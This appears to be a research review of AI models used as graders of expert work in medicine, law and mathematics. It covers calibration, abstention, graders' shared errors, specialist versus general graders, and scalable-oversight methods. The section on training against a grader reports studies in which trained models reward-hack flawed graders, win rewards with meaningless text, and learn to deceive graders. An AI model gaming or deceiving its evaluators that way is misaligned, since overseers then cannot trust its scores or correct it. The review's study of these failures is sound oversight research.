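Tools can produce evidence that no document contains. Test results helped most AI reviewers reject fewer acceptable code changes. One of the six systems in Han and colleagues' study answered questions by querying the database, and its retrieved material included the queries and their results. Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers without that material and 26.0% with it. It identified, for example, some queries that had calculated a mean instead of a median. When given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8% of the wrong ones.

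The grader could read these queries but could not run its own because it had no access to the database. A grader with that access might catch more errors, although it would still have to choose the right query, including which cells to count.

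## Do graders know when they are wrong?

Graders usually give little warning when they are wrong. Most are more confident than their accuracy justifies, and they rarely decline to grade. Training a model to judge has made its confidence more reliable in some tests and less reliable in others. No published study seems to have tested how training on medical or legal texts affects a grader's confidence.

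Experts would save a lot of work if a grader's confidence reliably indicated whether its verdicts were correct. A hospital could then accept the high-confidence verdicts and have physicians check only the rest.

### Calibration and its limits

A grader is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $n$ verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and calculate

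$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated grader has an ECE of 0.

Suppose a grader assigns 95% confidence to 200 verdicts and is right on 150. Its accuracy is 75%, which is 20 points below its confidence. It assigns 60% confidence to another 50 verdicts and is right on 30, so its accuracy there equals its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts, or $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.16$.

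If physicians check only the verdicts with less than 80% confidence, they read 50 and find 20 errors. The other 50 errors, 71% of the total, are among the confident verdicts that nobody checks. A hospital that trusted the stated 95% confidence would expect only 10 errors among those verdicts.

Correcting the grader's confidence from 95% to 75% would bring the ECE to zero, and the hospital would know to expect 50 errors. It wouldn't help anyone find them, because all 200 verdicts would still have the same confidence. To find them, the hospital needs a grader that is less confident when it is wrong. The AUC measures how well a grader's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rescaling a judge's confidence cut its ECE on RewardBench from 0.235 to 0.032, but the AUC was 0.587, not far above the 0.5 that guessing gives. On RM-Bench, the AUC was no better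 than chance.

### Four ways to measure confidence

| Method | Procedure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the grader for a number from 0 to 100 | What the model writes when asked, which may imitate how people express certainty |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model gave to its verdict | How strongly it favoured that verdict over the alternatives |
| Repeated sampling | Run the grader several times and count the most common verdict | How consistent the grader is with itself |
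| Panel disagreement | Give the same answer to several models | How far other models reach the same verdict |

None of these directly measures correctness. A grader with a false belief about a drug may make the same mistake ten times out of ten, and a panel of models trained on similar texts may make it too.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried the first three methods on 14 general models. The test was JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. For token probabilities, they took the larger of $p(A)$ and $p(B)$, where

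$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}$$

and $l_A$ and $l_B$ are the raw scores the model gives to the two verdicts before writing one. For repeated sampling, they ran each grader ten times. The table shows the ECE for three of the models, with their accuracy when they stated their confidence.

| Grader | Accuracy | Stated | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
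| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The less accurate graders were also more overconfident, and no method was best for all three. Four other models scored 20% to 42%, well below chance. Something besides poor judgment, such as unreadable output, may have lowered their scores, so their calibration figures are less trustworthy.

GPT-4.1 was wrong on 129 of the 350 pairs, and how many of those errors expert review would catch depends heavily on the confidence cut-off. If experts reread every verdict with a stated confidence of 90% or less, they would read 217 and find about 107 of the errors. With a cut-off of 85%, they would read only 90 and find about 49. Rereading 90 verdicts at random would find about 33, so the stated confidence helps somewhat, but most of the errors had a stated confidence above 85%.

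### Real clinical questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose AI graders with 149 physicians. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in practice, with answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians compared two answers at a time to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system wrote them. They judged accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then graded the same pairs.

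The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five qualities, whereas Vishwanath and colleagues had found that general models beat it. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company ran the survey and paid the physicians, though none of the researchers work there.

The general models mostly agreed with the physicians about the best system but ranked the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which without ties is

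$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of systems that the grader and the physicians put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. Pooling the three models gave −0.067.

That last figure is based on very little data, so it is weak evidence that the pooled grades were worthless. It compares rankings of four systems, so each ranking contains only six pairs. Feng and colleagues don't specify what they averaged, but all four reported values are multiples of 1/15, as averages over the five qualities would be. If that is what they are, the pooled models and the physicians agreed on the order of 14 pairs and disagreed on 16. Agreement on one more pair would have raised the average to zero. The physicians also rated Claude and Gemini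 almost equally accurate, so the order of those two could easily have been reversed.

The negative average shows that the pooled models disagreed with the physicians about the best system on at least one quality. A grader that ranks the same system first as the physicians do gets at least three of the six pairs right, so its tau can't be negative.

Feng and colleagues also call the models overconfident because their verdicts showed wider margins between systems than the physicians' did. The models never gave a confidence for their verdicts, so this is a different problem from poor calibration. The prompt may have widened the margins because it allowed ties only for answers the models couldn't tell apart. Physicians, by contrast, rated Claude's and Gemini's answers equally accurate about 45% of the time. Combining ratings from many physicians with different standards also narrows the margins,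 while a single model may apply much the same standard throughout.

### Declining to grade

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked short answers to 3,800 German exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The models were all general rather than medical, came from the Gemini, Gemma, GPT and Qwen families, and were mostly small or inexpensive.

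The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the consensus of the other nine. The models and physicians differed much more in how often they abstained:

| Grader | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
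| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with the physicians most, and neither abstained in any of its 19,000 verdicts. On the questions that all ten physicians marked, Gemini disagreed with their consensus about 12% of the time, and it did not flag any of these cases by abstaining. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B abstained most and agreed with the physicians least.

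The prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it told the models to act as a medically knowledgeable person but let them abstain only if they lacked medical knowledge. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning.

Abstaining more often would help only if a grader abstained on the verdicts it was likely to get wrong, and Philipp and colleagues did not test this. They recommend measuring how the error rate falls as a grader withholds its least certain verdicts. The grader in the earlier example was wrong on 70 of 250 verdicts, or 28%. If it withheld the 50 verdicts in which it had 60% confidence, it would still be wrong on 25% of the other 200. Franzone and colleagues taught a grader to reward legal answers that abstain, which is different from teaching it to withhold its own verdicts.

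Graders may find their own errors especially hard to notice. Five of the nine graders had also written answers, and four of these gave their own answers scores 8 to 16 points higher than models from other families did. Part of the difference could be general leniency, because the comparison did not adjust for how generously each grader marked others' answers.

Pooling added almost nothing here either. The best combination of five models had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini alone. Pooling helped more in Tian and colleagues' study, where a majority vote was right on 80% of the JudgeBench pairs and the best single model on 77%. When Qwen3-235B was given the other models' verdicts and reasons before deciding, its accuracy rose to 86% and its ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 50% when it was given the same material.

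### Does specialized training make confidence less reliable?

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-matched evidence on judge training. It compares three J1 models, which developers had trained to reason before giving a verdict, with their base models given only a prompt. The table shows the ECE of the models' stated confidence before and after judge training. PPE Correctness contains pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding.

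| Base model | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 → 0.213 | 0.188 → 0.263 | 0.038 → 0.007 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 → 0.105 | 0.107 → 0.113 | 0.027 → 0.043 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 → 0.074 | 0.145 → 0.155 | 0.045 → 0.078 |

Training improved calibration in some cases and worsened it in others. The clearest harm was to the 8-billion-parameter model on JudgeBench. Its accuracy was 54.9% both before and after training, so the rise in ECE means it became more confident without being right more often. The 70-billion-parameter model's ECE fell on PPE Correctness, but its accuracy also rose, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same.

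The closest matched test of domain tuning asked models to label medical terms, not to grade answers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* had the medically tuned UltraMedical and the general Llama-3.1-8B decide whether terms in patients' records were jargon. UltraMedical was wrong on 368 terms that Llama got right, calling 367 of them jargon when they were ordinary terms. On these 368 terms, its average margin for the wrong label was equivalent to about 95% confidence. On the 197 terms that only Llama got wrong, Llama's margin was equivalent to about 84% confidence.

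Studies that compare unmatched medical and general models disagree about which are better calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model answering questions about images had an average expected calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for a general model. But *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that general models were also overconfident on such questions and that larger ones were no better, so medical training can't be the only cause of overconfidence. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found that medical models were better calibrated than general ones when judging medical facts, though still poorly calibrated.

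Specialized training can improve accuracy on a narrow checking task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with only 15 million parameters, trained to detect when a scan report's conclusion contradicts its findings. The model's balanced accuracy on artificially inserted errors was 94.4%, compared with 84.0% for the best prompted general model. The study is less informative about calibration because the general models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, while the small model produced a probability.

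### How training can produce overconfidence

When the training label is a single word, such as "pass", the loss for each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that word. Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the verdict. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards certainty on examples it already gets right. A model that has nearly memorized its training set may be 99% confident on new answers but right on only 75% of them.

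A single label also hides disagreement among experts. If seven of ten physicians pass an answer but the label records only "pass", the training loss is lowest when the model is certain that the answer passes. Training on all ten verdicts would put the lowest loss at a predicted pass probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because a correct verdict earns the same reward at 55% confidence as at 99%.

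Skewed training scores can also make a grader overconfident on harder answers. If experts passed 90% of the training answers, a grader that passes everything with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on that mix. On a harder set where experts pass only half, the same grader is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Balancing the training scores, as PrecepTron's developers did, may help. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), an untrained model predicted a judge's middling scores better than the judge's extreme ones, while a model trained on a balanced range of scores stayed calibrated across the range.

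These mechanisms are plausible, but no study has isolated them in graders of expert work. There is good evidence, though, that training can disturb a model's calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 3.7 points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, by 0.13. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration can change considerably after one extra pass through the training data.

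*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Unfamiliar work may make this problem worse. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found a larger overestimate on problems unlike those in training.

### Getting more useful confidence

One easy fix may be to present a grader's verdict as the user's before asking the grader how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Presenting it as the user's lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the confidence measure. The experiment covered only multiple-choice answers.

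Developers can also train a model to report how confident it is. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training improved calibration and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even on medical and legal questions outside the training data. It did not change accuracy. Here too, the models were answering questions, not grading.

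Radharapu and colleagues instead trained a probe, a small model that reads a grader's internal state and predicts whether its verdict is correct. Training minimizes the Brier score,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability that verdict $i$ is correct, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Unlike a reward for correct verdicts alone, this penalizes overconfidence. For verdicts that are right 75% of the time, always predicting 95% gives an average penalty of 0.228, while predicting 75% gives 0.188.

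The probe was not trained on JudgeBench, but its expected calibration error (ECE) there was roughly half that of stated confidence for the J1 models and their base models. It did worse than stated confidence on RewardBench, where the graders were usually right and the probe underestimated how likely they were to be right. Its AUC on JudgeBench ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, so for some graders it barely separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

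The probe also needs access to the grader's internal state, which companies don't usually provide for their largest models. It must be trained on verdicts already known to be right or wrong, and Radharapu and colleagues used 4,000. Experts would take about 670 hours to label that many at 10 minutes each. Reusing labels from another field might save some of that time, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not tested whether a confidence correction fitted on one task works on another.

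## When does specialization help or harm oversight?

A specialist grader helps oversight most when it catches errors that a general-purpose grader misses, even if it is less accurate overall. It can do harm when the graded model is better than the experts whose scores the specialist learned from, or when developers use the specialist to train a model and that model learns to exploit its weaknesses. General-purpose graders share many mistakes with one another and with the models they grade, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

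### When no label is certain

Tests of graders usually treat the experts' verdicts as correct, which becomes a problem when the graded model is at least as capable as the experts. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Bowman and colleagues had this case in mind in 2022 when they defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

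Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients, and later test results show that 92 of the diagnoses were right. A panel of physicians who haven't seen those results accepts 84 of the right diagnoses but rejects the other 8 because the diseases are rare. It also rejects 5 of the 8 wrong diagnoses. A specialist that reproduces the panel's verdicts exactly will reject the same 13 diagnoses, 8 of which are right. Its kappa with the panel is 1, so by the usual statistics it is a perfect grader. But if its verdicts were used as training rewards, the model would learn to stop suggesting the rare diseases.

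The problem grows as the model improves. If the model gets 98 diagnoses right and the panel's habits stay the same, nearly nine in ten of the specialist's rejections will be mistakes, up from about six in ten.

No published study seems to have measured this effect in a grader trained on experts' scores. The closest evidence comes from simple programs that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that three such programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems whose answers are long or can be written in many equivalent ways. On general science questions, one program rejected more than half of the correct answers. A panel's standard is more flexible than a set of rules, but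 it also reflects the answers its members expected to see.

A generalist isn't limited to one panel's views, so it may recognize a correct answer that the panel would reject. But it may share the graded model's mistakes, as Li and colleagues warn. If both models learned an outdated drug dose from a source the experts also rely on, even perfect agreement with the experts would not reveal the error.

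Some labels don't depend on anyone's opinion. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis months later. Researchers can also plant errors in good work, as OpenAI did to train CriticGPT, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

### Graders favour models that resemble them

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistic called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to measure how similar different models' mistakes are. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

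Observed agreement is the average probability that two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question. Let $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If every question has $K$ options, the agreement expected from two unrelated models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\,\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{K-1}.$$

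The formula adjusts for accuracy because two good models often agree by both being right. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and are certain of every answer. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on 65.3% of questions. If these two agree on 75%, their CAPA is $(0.75 - 0.653)/(1 - 0.653)$, or 0.28, which means they share more mistakes than chance would produce.

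Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. Every grader gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained much of this, since more accurate models also tend to be more alike. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were generally weaker for larger graders. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

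Multiple-choice accuracy measures the quality of written answers imperfectly, so the adjustment may have missed some real differences. Still, the result suggests that choosing a grader from another company doesn't guarantee impartial grading. Graders also don't always give higher scores to models from their own family. In *FUSE*, GPT-4o-mini rated answers from other GPT models as more harmful than other graders did.

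More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this by dividing 130 models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those in its group from other developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, graders will share more of the graded model's blind spots just as people come to rely more on AI grading.

### How many votes a panel is worth

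Later studies of graders support this concern. If $n$ graders have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, the panel contains about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

unrelated graders. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent graders. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as unrelated graders would.

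A grader with different errors improves a majority vote only if it is also reasonably accurate. Small open models were less accurate than frontier models, but their errors had little in common with those of the frontier models. Adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8. On one dataset, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the frontier ones, the mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate of any tested, at 71.3%. On another, where the small models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

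Specialized training did little to make errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models to judge and compared them with their untrained versions. The average correlation between errors fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent graders with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, but many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't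 choose.

Graders with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three inexpensive general models with two decision models, which are trained to give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. When one decision model, Jev, was wrong and most confident, the general models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Human raters had often disagreed about the cases Jev got wrong, so some of those verdicts may be defensible.

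Because of this overlap, giving the easy cases to a decision model and the rest to a general model was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single grader. But it saved money, since the general models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

### Adding a specialist to a generalist

When two models grade the same work, the overlap between their errors can matter more than their individual accuracy. Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers and Generalist A misses 80 of them. Generalist B misses 90% of those 80, so using both leaves 72 undetected. A specialist catches only half of all the wrong answers, fewer than Generalist A. But if its errors are independent of A's, it catches half of the 80 that A missed, so using it with A leaves 40 undetected.

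False alarms also count. Suppose each generalist fails 40 of the 800 correct answers, and 30 of these are the same. The specialist is stricter and fails 120, only 6 of which A also failed. If experts read every answer that at least one grader fails, the results are:

| Graders | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers failed | Answers for experts to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist A | 80 | 40 | 160 |
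| Generalists A and B | 72 | 50 | 178 |
| Generalist A and the specialist | 40 | 154 | 314 |

The specialist finds 40 more errors but gives experts another 154 answers to read, which would take about 26 hours at 10 minutes each. Generalist B adds 18 answers and finds 8 more errors. If experts instead read 154 randomly chosen answers that A had passed, they would find about 15 errors. The specialist is therefore worth using in this case, despite its false alarms.

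Whether adding a specialist helps depends on how independent its errors are from the generalist's. If the specialist caught only 8 of the errors that generalist A missed, experts would have to read 122 more answers to find those 8, while reading 122 answers at random would find about 12 errors. So before adding a specialist, a team should measure what share of the generalist's missed errors it catches, which can't be inferred from the specialist's overall accuracy.

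To do this, experts have to read a random sample of the answers the generalist passed. In the example, 200 such answers would contain about 19 errors. That is enough to recognize a specialist that adds almost nothing, but a true catch rate of 50% could easily be measured as 30% or 70%.

### Training a model against a grader

A grader's gaps become more serious when developers use its scores as rewards. Suppose a grader agrees with experts on 95% of ordinary answers but always passes one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of what the model writes. A test before training would show about 94% agreement. But the bad answers earn high rewards, so training makes them more common. Once they make up half of the model's answers, agreement falls to 47.5%, even though the grader hasn't changed.

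Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of decline in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, to write answers that met a rubric's criteria. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both general models, graded the answers during training. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers but had no effect on training.

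At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met in an answer and counted how many of those judgments all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
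| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel's members could share the same mistakes, but the HealthBench results were similar. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, such as passing an answer that met only part of a criterion, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

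Using a stronger grader in training did not fix flaws in the rubric. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultation. A model's score on its training rubric rose while its performance on criteria not used in training fell. A grader from the model family that supplied the rewards passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterward.

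These graders were generalists, so the results show the danger of a weak grader, not of a specialized one. Huang and colleagues tested specialization more directly by fine-tuning a small reasoning model to check mathematical answers against a reference. Fine-tuning made the grader more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but when they used it to train another model, that model learned to earn rewards with meaningless text. The trained model's best average score on mathematics tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original grader.

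Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, repeated this matched comparison. Before training, the fine-tuned grader was 97.9% accurate and its base model 93.3%. On hard problems, models exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and its base model in one. Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the starting models to produce some meaningless answers. Exploitation would probably be less common in ordinary training, where a model may never produce an answer that triggers the grader's flaw.

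Fine-tuning doesn't always create such gaps. In the same study, no model exploited xVerify, another small grader fine-tuned for checking answers. Huang and colleagues also found that graders like xVerify, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, were harder to fool than those that reason first.

The reverse seems to hold for open-ended requests, where the grader has no reference answer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to reproduce the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, which stood in for human raters. Fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter grader's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.42 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet every model trained with a grader that gave scores directly eventually exploited it.

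Models trained with graders that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. But when Liu and colleagues read one such model's answers, they found it had learned to deceive the graders instead of answering well. Its answers also fooled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on a public benchmark, so a second grader might not have revealed the problem.

Panels can fail in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of its own answers that it passed rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. A panel of models from three families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Zhou had prevented the small model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. When it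 could reason at length, it was right far more often, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was under 9 points.

When the grader had to commit to its own answer before judging, it passed 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%. This works only if the grader can solve the problem. Otherwise it will reject correct answers that differ from its own.

### Measuring oversight of a stronger model

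Researchers can't directly measure how well people supervise a model that knows more than anyone. They can instead create a similar gap on tasks with known answers. One method, weak-to-strong supervision, uses a weak model in place of the human experts:

1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on a task and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly.
2. They train a larger model on those labels.
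3. They train another copy of the larger model on the correct labels, to see how well it could have done.
4. They compare the results on questions with known answers.

The small model in this method is a kind of specialist. Goel and colleagues ran the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the small supervisors were right 79.2% of the time. The larger models reached 82.5% after training on the supervisors' labels and 86.3% after training on correct ones. The share of the gap that weak supervision closed was

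$$\frac{82.5 - 79.2}{86.3 - 79.2} \approx 0.46.$$

The larger models therefore learned to do better than their supervisors. Grading them by agreement with the supervisors would have counted some of that improvement as error.

The larger models gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed most from the supervisor's, though the relationship was much weaker after adjusting for differences in accuracy. This suggests that a specialist can be useful to a stronger model if the specialist has knowledge the model lacks. But all the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the tasks had clear answers. An expert's mistakes about a research proposal may be more systematic, and so easier for a model to learn, than a small model's mistakes about a simple question.

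Sandwiching instead tests how well people perform with help. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a version in which a non-expert supervises a strong model with some form of help, and an expert who can reliably judge the result evaluates it. The method gets its name because the model's ability falls between theirs. Suppose law students find 60% of the errors in AI-written contracts on their own and 75% with a grader's comments, while experienced lawyers find 85%. The grader has closed 60% of the gap between the students and the lawyers. Running the same test with a specialist and a generalist would show which helps people more, and it may not be the one with the higher kappa.

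Help from AI can also mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people overseeing an AI system they knew was usually but not always right, and finds that it was hard to give them useful help. A fair sandwiching test should therefore include cases where the grader is confidently wrong.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, so it can't directly test the hardest case, where no such experts exist. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial solution for work that no single expert can judge. Each specialist gives only the information they can, such as ruling out one answer. Suppose every question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, its answer will match the excluded option one time in three. If the model picks the excluded option on 5% of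 questions, about 15% of its answers are wrong, although nobody has identified the right ones. The method assumes that experts are correct about what they rule out.

These scalable oversight methods remain mostly experimental. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Choosing a grader

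The evidence supports starting with a strong general model and an expert's rubric or reference answers, then adding or training a specialist if tests show a need. A team can make the decision in five steps:

1. **Check what labels exist.** Use later outcomes or test results where possible, and experts' scores where they agree reasonably well. With fewer than about 50 scored answers, keep them all for testing. With more, train a specialist on some and compare it with its base model on the rest. Do the same when tuning a prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a prompt tuned on 15 software directories agreed with human labels 80% of the time on that set but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. If experts barely agree, settle the standard before training anything.

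2. **Ask how stable the task is.** A specialist suits work with a fixed format and fixed criteria. Retest it whenever the graded model changes, since fine-tuned judges do worse on answers from newer models, as Singh and colleagues found. A model in training changes constantly, so have experts check new samples throughout and use a different grader for the final evaluation. The developers of *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a medical model, used a small grader for training and GPT-4.1 for evaluation, and compared both with a doctor's labels on 200 items.

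3. **Settle where the data can go.** If it can't leave the building, compare a specialist with the best general model that can run locally, and give both the same rubric and reference answers.

4. **Estimate the cost at the expected volume.** At 5 cents per answer, a general model can grade 100,000 answers for \$5,000. Having two physicians score 100 training answers would cost about the same if each score takes 10 minutes and their time costs \$150 an hour. Training a specialist to save money therefore makes sense only for a large and continuing workload.

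5. **Decide how much harm a missed error could do.** Li and colleagues propose three tiers of clinical risk, with evaluation requirements that depend on the tier. For low-risk work, such as sorting drafts by quality, one inexpensive grader may be enough. Where a missed error could injure someone, let either a generalist or a specialist send an answer to an expert, provided the specialist catches enough of the generalist's misses to justify its false alarms. Experts should also keep reading a random sample of the answers that both graders pass, because neither grader can reveal the errors they share.
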